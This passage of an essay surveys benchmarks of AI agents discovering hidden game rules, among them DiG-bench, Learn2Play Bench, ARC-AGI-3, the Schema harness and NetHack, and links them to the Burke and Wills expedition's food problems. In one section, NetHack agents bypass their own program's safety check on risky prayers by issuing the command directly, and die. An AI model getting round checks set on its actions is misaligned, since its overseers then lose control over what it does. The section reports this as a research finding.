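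With more time, an AI could compare what many informants do. Suppose each village has a one in two chance of keeping a given useless step. The chance that five unrelated villages all keep it is then 1 in 32, so a step they all share probably matters. This works only if the villages developed their recipes separately. If they all learned from the same ancestors, five villages are hardly better evidence than one. Healthy people prepared nardoo in such different ways that the comparison might have drawn attention away from the recipe and towards the fish they ate with it.

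None of this would help if the local people stayed away, so an adviser at Cooper Creek would first have had to persuade Burke to stop driving them off.

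## AI agents learning the hidden rules of invented games

An agent with no one to teach it has to learn from the results of its own actions. Researchers test this ability in AI agents with hidden-rule games, in which players must work out the rules, and often the goal, by playing. Language models are trained on so much text about the real world that it is hard to tell whether a good answer about cassava, for example, comes from reasoning or memory. The rules of a newly invented game that has been kept private can't be in the training data, so a model that wins must have learned them from its own moves or guessed them from their resemblance to those of other games.

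### People without familiar cues

Such guesses help people a great deal. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They made other versions by changing how things looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each of the main versions, and nobody told them the goal.

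| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
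| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly all players went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures slowed players down more than plain blocks did.

The players of the last version were presumably no less intelligent than the others, but they took eleven times as long as people playing the original. They moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, which suggests the true difference was even larger.

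On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. An AI system that learned purely by trial and error needed about 4 million either way, because it had no prior expectations about what the pictures meant.

### A survival game with altered rules

Language models have the opposite problem, because they have many expectations, some of which may be wrong for the world they are in. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering Crafter, a game in which the player finds food and water, fights zombies and makes tools. In the altered worlds, lava might be harmless, cows might attack, and mining stone might produce diamonds. A program checked that every task was still possible.

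The agents used GPT-4, so their scores are now only of historical interest. One agent scored 8.0 per cent in ordinary Crafter, on a measure that combines its success rates at 22 tasks. It scored 1.3 per cent in a world with new survival and crafting rules, and 9.2 per cent when the researchers told it those rules.

Another agent kept a library of plans that had worked and threw away the failures. It scored 1.5 per cent in a world with new crafting rules, compared with 4.6 per cent for the agent without a library. Tang and colleagues think that recording only successes made it hard for the agent to work out what had caused them. A third agent wrote down the rules it inferred, but its list covered only about 28 per cent of the true ones.

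### DiG-bench

By 2026 models were much better at this. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 new games written entirely in text, so failures cannot be blamed on trouble interpreting images. The player sees a short string of characters, usually on one line, and in most games has fewer than ten possible actions. Each game has up to 16 levels. Players lose a life if they run out of moves on a level, and lose the game if they run out of lives. They know this much, but not what the characters mean, what the actions do or how to win.

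The rules are strange enough to be hard to guess. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. The team published 21 of the games and kept the other 49 private.

In game P-21, for example, the player learns over the first two levels that using the letter n builds a bridge over a barrier. Level 3 has a triple barrier, written vvv, which the bridge is too short to cross. The player switches to creative mode, a sandbox in which moves don't count towards the level's limit, and finds by experimenting that building a bridge while standing on a ~ makes the bridge three times as long. By now it is too late to win the level, so the player uses up the remaining moves to restart it. On the second attempt, the player carries the ~ to the barrier, stands on it, builds the longer bridge and crosses to the goal.

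Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. The next best model, GPT-5.5, won about a quarter of them, and the weakest won one. Opus 5 won only eight of the 20 games that were generally hardest for models.

At least one person beat each of the 70 games on the first attempt, though some people played for more than an hour. A typical person might not beat them all, because many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts and different people may have beaten different games. Pooling the eight models' wins in the same way gives 57 games.

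Battleday and colleagues also measured how much it helps to be told the rules. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of how each game worked and how to win it, but no advice on tactics. Gemini won 69 games with this help and 18 without it. In the one game it still lost, it cleared seven of the eight levels instead of two. It also almost stopped using creative mode, since it had little left to find out.

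Gemini could therefore already plan and carry out the moves for nearly every game, and its main difficulty was discovering the rules. The difference of 51 games may be an underestimate, because the figure of 18 includes every game Gemini won at least once, and it played some games more than once. Averaging over its runs gives about 12.

Opus 5, which came out five months after Gemini, had to discover the rules for itself. It won 50 games, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap between Gemini's results without the rules and with them. This is good evidence that a more capable model can partly make up for not being told the rules, at least in worlds as small as these. But Battleday and colleagues suspect that recent models have trained on so many game-like environments that a new short game often combines elements already in their training. If so, some of Opus 5's advantage came from experience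 with similar games.

### Learning over repeated attempts

A DiG-bench player learns during a single game, whereas *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve when they replay the same game. The researchers wrote 20 text games with new and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. In another, DreamGarden, actions have delayed effects on an ecosystem.

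An agent gets five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest, which include DreamGarden. Ten games are identical on every attempt. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts, but the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues scaled the scores so that 100 equals a reference score, which is the best possible result in 14 of the games.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. They earned extra money for the highest scores and could not use AI or write programs. The table shows each player's best and average attempts, averaged over the games, with the hardest five counting more. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses.

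| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average of all students | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The best students had slightly higher peak scores than any agent, but the best agents did better on average. The comparison favours the students, because Li and colleagues picked the top-scoring student in each game afterwards, while each agent's score is an average of three trials. The agents scored far higher than the average student.

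The three best students varied their play more than agents using Opus 5 did. On the games that stay the same, the overlap between consecutive attempts was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical sequences of actions. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents. The student figure comes from only 39 drops, so the difference could be partly luck.

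### Why a summary can be worse than the full record

An agent that plays repeatedly has to carry what it learns in one attempt into the next. Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with the same models. The simplest was to give the agent a complete record of its earlier moves and their results. The others summarised the record as lessons, rules or standard procedures.

With Kimi K3, the complete record did best or tied for best on every measure. Attempts using it averaged 48.0, compared with about 40 for two methods that wrote lessons. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, beat the complete record by 51.3 to 48.2. Across the three models tested, the complete record gave the highest average score and the fastest improvement, but not the highest peak. It is therefore a good default, though not always the best choice.

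GemForge, a game about combining gems into more valuable ones, shows how a summary can do harm. One agent using EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its next set of instructions prohibited combining any gems of the second or third tier, including pairs it had not tried. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over five attempts, out of a possible 791. This is the hot stove effect again, except that here a written rule kept the agent from discovering that the rule was wrong. The full record would have shown that the rule was based on a single failure.

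An agent with the complete record can still draw such conclusions itself. In OpenCode, another agent decided after a failed combination that it should "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan that scored 426.

Some agents learned the right rules and still failed. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns rooms to arriving guests without breaking hidden taboos about who may sleep where. An agent using Opus 5 correctly wrote down that actors could not stay next to scholars and that guests with lanterns could not have a room with a mirror. It then gave each guest the first safe room, until an actor arrived and no safe room was left. On the next attempt, it kept some rooms free for guests who would be hard to place. Its score rose only from 100 to 115 out of 200, and the guests had changed, so the revised plan is better evidence of learning than the score.

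Agents also remembered what had worked without working out why. In Poisoner, the player infers a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts. An agent using the small model GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the menu changed. Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and looked for them in each new menu. Similarly, someone who has learned only which bush on one creek bears fruit would not know what to look for at the next creek.

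### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

The best-known hidden-rule games are in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game is a grid of coloured squares that changes as the player acts. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and must work out what counts as winning.

The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. For each level, it is roughly:

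score = (human's actions / agent's actions)²

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human action count at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and thinking does not count as an action. The test therefore measures how much an agent learns from each action, however long it thinks between them.

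ARC Prize tests models in two setups, neither of which includes the rules of the games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, the AI company's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Model, with month of release in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
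| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 0.37% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | |

Gemini scored highest of the four models tested at the launch in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Sol's scores, 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones. They may exaggerate the effect of the adapted setup, because OpenAI says in its own title that the settings "tripled" the score, which fits the public score better than the hidden one.

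The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested both setups on hidden games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Constantin (2026) stresses the gap between Astra's two scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions. The adapted score is more relevant to what an AI system can discover, because an adviser at Cooper Creek could remember its reasoning after people acted on its advice. François Chollet, who devised the tests, accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not made for ARC-AGI-3, but he does not accept software built around the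 test.

A harness can contain a kind of know-how. In one early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so such details may change. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game.

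The rise from below 1 per cent to 100 probably overstates how much better models became at discovering rules. The squared formula gives a slow win almost the same score as a complete failure. Models also had trouble seeing the games. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, as closely as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37 per cent on the originals, cleared every level of the text versions, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people.

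Later models may also have been prepared for this kind of puzzle, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Keeping a new game private therefore does not guarantee that a model has to discover much, because most of the game's parts may be familiar.

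### Schema, a harness that turns theories into programs

Astra developed its shorthand unprompted. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that makes any model work in a similar way. It gives the agent a place to store its theory of the game, and tools for four steps:

1. The agent writes its theory as a computer program, which predicts what the game will show after each action.
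2. The harness replays every action so far through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong. The agent revises the program and runs the check again.
3. The agent searches for a plan inside the program. It can try thousands of imaginary moves this way without making a real one. The aim may be to win, or to reach a position that would test a doubtful rule.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and hands control back to the agent.

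The program *P* computes (*o*′, *z*′) = *P*(*z*, *o*, *a*), where *o* is the agent's current view, *z* is the program's memory of the current situation and *a* is the action. The outputs *o*′ and *z*′ are the predicted next view and the updated memory.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The program now explained 138 of the 139 moves so far. After the agent added a rule for the colour change, the program explained all 139. A search through 795 simulated positions then found a 15-move route to the end of the level.

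The DiG-bench game P-3 shows how the method deals with a wrong theory. The player can ask whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d obeys a hidden rule, and must then pass a quiz, losing a life for each mistake. On level 3, the agent learned that "a" was valid and guessed that strings had to end in a. But "ba" was invalid, so the agent guessed that strings had to start and end with a. Then it learned that "ac" was valid, which refuted that theory too. The agent's third theory was that a string needs more a's than b's.

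This rule fitted every result so far, and the agent tested it on three more strings. It correctly predicted that "baa" and "cad" would pass and "abba" would fail. It then got all eight quiz questions right, which had a 1 in 256 chance of happening by guessing. The investigation took 12 questions. With the same model and a basic harness, three runs of P-3 ended at levels 3, 4 and 5 of eight.

### What Schema added

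Zeng and colleagues compared the same models with and without Schema. The DiG-bench figures are averages of three runs on the 21 public games. "Effort" means how much thinking the model does before it acts.

| Test | Model | Without Schema | With Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| DiG-bench, medium effort | GPT-6 Astra | 8.7 games | 19.3 games |
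| DiG-bench, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 18.0 games | 20.3 games |

Battleday and colleagues found that ordinary agent harnesses did not help with DiG-bench, so the benefit probably comes from Schema's particular method rather than from extra tools. The benefit was much larger at medium effort than at maximum, perhaps because a model that thinks for longer does some of this checking anyway.

In the main comparison at medium effort, agents also lost fewer lives with Schema (34) than with the basic harness (96). With Schema, they could settle more of their doubts by asking questions or replaying old evidence instead of risking a life on an untested answer.

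All these games were public, so anyone developing a harness could study them. The gains might be smaller on hidden games, although the four steps are not specific to any puzzle.

Zeng and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see which ones mattered. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that had taken people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
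| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

All the weakened versions did clearly worse than the original, though ten games are too few to rank them with much confidence. Without the check on past moves, one agent changed its program to explain a new puzzle and made it worse at explaining an old one. The share of past moves it could explain fell from 98 to 65 per cent. Another agent, without the planning tool, had a program that matched all 252 earlier moves, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions to finish a level that the full version finished in 65.

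The agent that kept following its plan when its predictions were wrong made the most instructive mistake. It planned 43 moves on the assumption that it could refuel at the same station repeatedly. The first move showed that a station disappears after use, but the agent carried out the other 42 anyway, returned to the empty spot and ran out of energy. Wills, by contrast, noticed that nardoo was not having the effect he expected, although he didn't know what to conclude.

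Li and colleagues examined the choice between keeping a complete record and keeping a short summary. Schema keeps both and tests the summary against the record, which is especially useful in a long game. MazeBench, for example, has 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems, and serious players may spend dozens of hours on it. GPT-6 Astra with Schema found 33 gems in 36 hours. The median for the 50 best human players was 29, and the best player found 80.

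After about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it or the ice ends. When it met a new ice maze almost 25,000 actions later, it added the room's layout to its program, left the sliding rule unchanged, and planned a route of 38 moves to the gem. Every prediction along the way was correct. By about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that wrote its theory in prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

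### Discovery when retries are cheap

In these games, greater intelligence can make up for much of what a newcomer doesn't know. The best agents now learn the rules without being taught, in about as many actions as good human players or fewer. Much of the recent improvement came from learning more from each trial. P-3 took 12 questions because the agent chose strings that could prove its theory wrong, and Schema drew new conclusions from replays of old moves without taking further risks.

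The agents still needed chances to retry with little penalty. The player in P-21 discovered the longer bridge in a sandbox and then deliberately ran out of moves to start again. Even with Schema, GPT-6 Astra lost an average of 1.6 lives per game at medium effort, and MazeBench lets players undo a move. The designers had also made sure that people could solve the DiG-bench and ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas nothing guarantees that a stranger can work out how to live in a desert before the food runs out. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself cautions that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the complexity of the real world.

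These results are therefore most relevant to the parts of the explorers' problem that resemble a game. Within days, an AI adviser with the skills of the best 2026 agents could probably have found a faster way to gather nardoo. It could also have kept a full record of what the men ate and how they felt, and dropped a theory as soon as a prediction failed. But any harm from nardoo would still have taken a long time to appear.

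## AI agents in games where death ends the run

In many games death is only a setback. A player who dies in Minecraft, a game of building and survival, comes back to life, usually without what they were carrying. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that died 605 times but killed the game's final dragon in just over 27 hours.

The explorers had one life each. The computer game NetHack is closer to their position, because a player who dies must start again from nothing in a different dungeon.

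### NetHack

To win NetHack, a game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. This usually takes tens of thousands of moves. The game generates a new dungeon each time and reveals the map only as the player explores.

Characters in NetHack get hungry, and they often eat the monsters they kill. Most fresh corpses are safe, but one more than about 50 turns old can cause food poisoning, which kills within 20 turns unless the player finds a cure. Eating a cockatrice turns the player to stone. Other mistakes do harm much later. Killing a peaceful creature lowers a hidden number called luck, and prayers fail while luck is below zero. A player close to death may pray for help hundreds of turns later and die, with little on the screen to connect the death to the earlier killing.

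NetHack players have written detailed guides to surviving the game, and reading its source code is practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). Language models have almost certainly been trained on the guides, so NetHack largely tests how well they apply know-how. But some facts change from game to game. A ruby potion may heal the player in one game and cause blindness in the next, and the guides can only explain how to find out, for example by checking what a shopkeeper charges for it. A traveller with good general bushcraft would be in a similar position at an unfamiliar creek.

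### From 1.57 per cent to a win

Researchers often score progress in NetHack from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 is a win and lower scores reflect how often human players who got that far went on to win. In an early BALROG ranking on the *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best model averaged 1.57 per cent.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra wrote its own harness and could consult reference material, including the game's source code. Kenny had spent months watching earlier models explain the rules correctly but fail to apply them. Ryan and colleagues describe the AI wins so far as narrow escapes that relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company's software finds a winning path through nearly 80 per cent of dungeons within five minutes, but it explores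 many continuations of the same game, so a death on one path has little effect on the search.

Know-how helps more when an agent can run it as a program. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 older models a library of 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or escaping from an emergency. Average progress nearly tripled, though only from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent. GPT-5, the strongest of the models, reached the fourth level in 84 per cent of games with the skills and 3 per cent without them. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes a similar result in a card game, where a skill library raised an agent's wins from three in ten to six in ten, although ten games are too few to rule out luck.

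### Lessons from dead players

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn from the deaths of earlier agents. Each agent started a NetHack game with no memory of previous games, but it inherited files of notes, instructions and programs. It also had an expert guide to the game. After every ten games, the same model read the records of all ten and revised the files for later agents.

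Six models went through 40 rounds of this. In each round, all six played the same ten new dungeons, always as a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. A game could last up to two hours or 50,000 actions. The table gives average scores in the game's own points.

| Model | Rounds 0–2 | Rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
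| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 showed a reliable rise. It made most of its gains in the first 11 rounds, and after that its average swung between about 3,500 and 16,700. The agent looked for a digging tool so that it could go deeper, and if it found none, it first killed monsters to gain experience.

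The rise is good evidence that one model can turn deaths into useful lessons, but weaker evidence that the others cannot. Each model had only one series of games, and the other five used earlier versions of the harness. Opus 5.5 was also far ahead before it had learned anything. A few long games can also dominate an average, as in round 10, when three of Opus 5.5's ten games supplied 69 per cent of its points.

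Writing more down did not guarantee a better score. By round 10, Opus 5 had written 8,237 lines of code, three times as many as Opus 5.5, but scored about a fifth as much. GPT-5.6 Sol's route-finding program never treated open doors as passable, because the text display shows open doors and some walls with the same dash. In one game, the agent kicked an open door, decided the level had no exit, went back upstairs and finished with 119 points. Opus 5.5's program got stuck at the same door, but the agent used another command to walk past it.

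The same learning method worked better in board games. Sol's win rate at Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, rose from 40 to 77.5 per cent, and Opus 5's score in a hard version of chess rose from 25 to about 66. One likely reason is better feedback. In chess, an expert program graded every move, whereas a NetHack agent's successors had to work out which of perhaps a thousand actions had led to its death. Board games are also shorter, and the whole board is visible.

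Each model played 410 games in total. A death was final for the agent that played, but later agents could learn from it. A series of agents can therefore keep taking risks that would eventually destroy or incapacitate a single agent, according to Cohen and colleagues' theorem on traps.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five lives in the same dungeon. GPT-5.6's best progress in five lives averaged 24.5 per cent when it had a complete, searchable record of its earlier lives, compared with 13.5 per cent when it did not. The difference in the first life was small. Because the dungeon stayed the same, the record could also give the agent know-how that was literally local, such as where the stairs and dangers were.

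### The agent that bypassed its own safety check

In NetHack, prayer heals a character who is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently, but otherwise it can be fatal. After the first round, Opus 5.5 had a program for playing the game that refused risky prayers. In the next round, an agent dug down to the eleventh level with a beginner's character and soon had only 3 of its 18 hit points left. It bypassed the program's check by typing the prayer command directly into the game, and died with 576 points.

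The model then required agents to pray only through the program. In round 10, an agent waited to pray until the program allowed it, at 8 of 94 hit points. The prayer healed the agent completely, and it went on to score 25,822. But Singh and colleagues note that later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died praying.

In this case the agent knew the rule and had a working tool to enforce it, but broke the rule when it was nearly dead. The Mozambican farmers who ate unprocessed cassava in 1981 also knew they shouldn't, but they were hungry. Slow or restrictive rules are hardest to follow in an emergency.

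### A grid with undisclosed rules

NetHack is a poor test of how agents cope with dangers that nobody has described, because guides to it are everywhere. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a small grid game to study this. The player must collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door within about 200 steps. It sees only the 25 squares around it, some of them wrongly. Hazards can spread from square to square, and the conditions change every 25 steps.

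Some squares are "rule tiles", whose effects the player has to discover. If the player has plenty of energy, a rule tile produces a piece of the key half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. Otherwise it becomes an empty square. The standard map contains only two visible pieces of the key, so the player has to get the third from a rule tile or from a square whose contents are still undetermined.

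The best of five models won 50 per cent of its games on the smallest grid, and the best on the largest grid won 38 per cent. Each figure comes from 50 games, so small differences between models mean little. Luck probably decided some games, since even a player who knew the rules could get nothing from the rule tiles. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now well behind the best available.

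The agents' habits are more informative than their scores. They did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and very little later, although the conditions kept changing. Some settled too early on a theory of how the tiles worked. Hazards reduced the score but did not end the game, so agents could win despite many mistakes. GPT-5.2 had an average score of −28.3 in the games it won on the largest grid. If hazards had been fatal, some of those games would probably have ended in death.

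### One life to learn

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) asked how many of a world's rules an AI system could work out from a single life. They used a version of the survival game Crafter that Tang and colleagues had altered. A language model explored it with no goal except to discover how it worked. The model had general knowledge that such games tend to contain enemies, resources and tools, but it was not given the specific rules.

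The system, called OneLife, then went through the record of that life. Whenever something changed, such as the player's health or a zombie's position, a language model wrote a small program that could explain the change. Each program, or "law", states when it applies and what it predicts. Many of these laws were wrong, so the system gave each a weight and combined their predictions:

P(v) ∝ p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × …

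Here p₁(v) is the probability the first law gives outcome v, and θ₁ is that law's weight. The system adjusts the weights to fit what happened. A law that predicts badly ends up with a weight near zero. Since any positive number to the power of zero is 1, that law then has almost no effect on the result.

To test the laws, Khan and colleagues showed the system the true next state of the game among several impossible ones. It ranked the true state first 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for random guessing and 10.8 per cent for an earlier method. The result is modest, though the system often placed the true state near the top. It also compared pairs of plans in three situations, such as fighting two zombies at once or making a sword first, and picked the better plan each time, which guessing would do one time in eight.

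The task was easier than learning about a real place, because the system could read the complete state of the game, down to the position of every zombie. Crafter had also been public for years, so the language model may have remembered some of its rules. But the system worked out its laws after the life was over. An agent that learned while playing could have run experiments to settle its doubts, as agents using Schema do.

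### Useful facts that agents ignored

An agent may also find what it needs and fail to use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in the files and documentation of coding and office tasks. In one set of tasks, the documentation described a command that returned the full solution. An agent using the model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.5 per cent of attempts and used the command in 0.5 per cent.

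The gap was smaller in a set of command-line tasks, where three models came across the solution in about 80 per cent of attempts and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 per cent.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents had ignored solutions because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7, one of the tested models, read its own reasoning and that of gpt-oss-120b from attempts in which the agent had seen a solution and did not use it. In most cases the agent never mentioned the solution, and GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. When the researchers put the solution into the agent's instructions instead, the agent generally used it, so it was able to understand what it had found.

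On the typed-command tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 37 per cent of attempts at its highest reasoning setting compared with 11 per cent at its lowest. Instructions to explore before acting also improved results. These were not the strongest models of 2026, so a superhuman AI might not have this weakness. The explorers may have had the same weakness. By June they were no longer living on the padlu beans that Wills had liked in May, though the beans may have gone out of season.

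### Games and real environments

The games differ from the places where explorers starved in ways that mostly make learning easier.

| | NetHack | Grid game | Real environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before harm shows | Often under 20 turns, sometimes hundreds | Usually one step | Weeks for konzo |
| Rarity of hazards | Common enough to kill most players | Common | A fish may poison one eater in a hundred |
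| Possible causes | Hundreds of monsters and objects, most with names | Nine kinds of tile | Thousands of substances, mostly invisible |
| Cost of a fatal mistake | One game, about $10 | A few points | A life |
| Could players discover the rules? | Public source code and hints in the game | The designers kept the games solvable | Nobody made sure of it |

The $10 is Opus 5.5's average cost for a game and its share of the review afterwards, over the first 11 rounds.

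The delay between a mistake and its effects probably makes the biggest difference. If a mistake in NetHack took 1,000 turns to show its effects, a game as long as Astra's would allow 37 successive rounds of testing. The explorers' 68 days allowed two rounds for an illness that took 30 days to appear. Time in NetHack also advances only when the player acts, so a faster agent sees the result sooner, whereas the explorers could not have sped up the effects of a bad diet.

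Repeated play also helps with many rare hazards. By the rule of three, if a model's agents have never died in a particular way in 410 games, that kind of death probably ends fewer than 1 per cent of games. NetHack also displays the cause when a player dies, whereas researchers still disagree about what killed Burke and Wills more than 160 years ago.

NetHack is harsher than Cooper Creek in one respect, since its monsters hunt the player almost from the start. Burke's men could spend whole days experimenting with food, although they had too little of it.

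### A closer test

Someone could build a closer test by altering NetHack, whose source code is public. The main changes would be:

1. Change which foods are safe and how to prepare them, so that the published guides are wrong.
2. Make some of the harm rare and some of it appear only after thousands of turns, without a message naming the cause.
3. Add inhabitants who eat safely but speak an invented language and cannot explain everything they do.
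4. Give each agent one life in each world, with new rules every time and no memory of earlier worlds.
5. Check that the inhabitants can survive, but not that a newcomer could work out how.

The experiment would measure the share of agents still alive some time after their starting food ran out. A second group would start with everything the inhabitants know. The difference in survival between the groups would show how much local know-how helped that model's agents survive, and testing stronger models would show whether the difference shrinks as intelligence grows. DiG-bench made a similar comparison by giving Gemini the rules, but its players could experiment safely. With 100 worlds per group, each survival rate would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points.

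NetHack has permanent death, the grid game has undisclosed rules, and *One Life to Learn* limits the system to a single life. None combines these features with slow, rare harm from unnamed causes. DiG-bench and Learn2Play Bench don't either, and it is unclear whether any existing test does. Even the altered NetHack would contain only hazards its designers had thought of.

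## How much local know-how is in the written record

An agent playing NetHack under changed rules could not rely on existing guides, but an AI in the real world usually can, because people have written down much of what Burke's party did not know. On the men's first evening at the depot, a language model trained on today's text could have described the nardoo plant, told them to sweep up the spore cases with a broom and eat the flour with fish, and warned them about vitamin B1 deficiency.

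It could not have given them a tested recipe. The surviving accounts describe both baked cakes and raw paste, and most come from visitors who wrote down what they happened to see. The visitors did not know about the enzyme, so they had little reason to note exactly how much water went into the paste or how long a cake stayed in the ashes.

The record on cassava is much better. The researchers who field-tested the wetting method measured the cyanide in the flour and wrote instructions for cooks who had never seen it done. An AI can pass on every figure a cook needs. But it can't learn from a book how much cyanide is in this year's flour, since that depends partly on the rain.

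### Plant uses known in one language

Camara-Leret and Bascompte (2021), in *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, examined how knowledge of medicinal plants is spread among languages in the north-western Amazon, New Guinea and North America. Their data covered 3,597 species, 12,495 medicinal uses and 236 Indigenous languages, according to Language Log's *Indigenous languages and medicinal knowledge*. More than 75 per cent of the uses (over 9,300) were known in only one language.

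Many of those languages are dying out. Threatened languages hold more than 86 per cent of this unique knowledge in North America and the Amazon, and 31 per cent in New Guinea, according to Swiss Plant Science Web's *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge*. Fewer than 5 per cent of the plant species are threatened, so in many places the plants will probably outlast the knowledge of how to use them.

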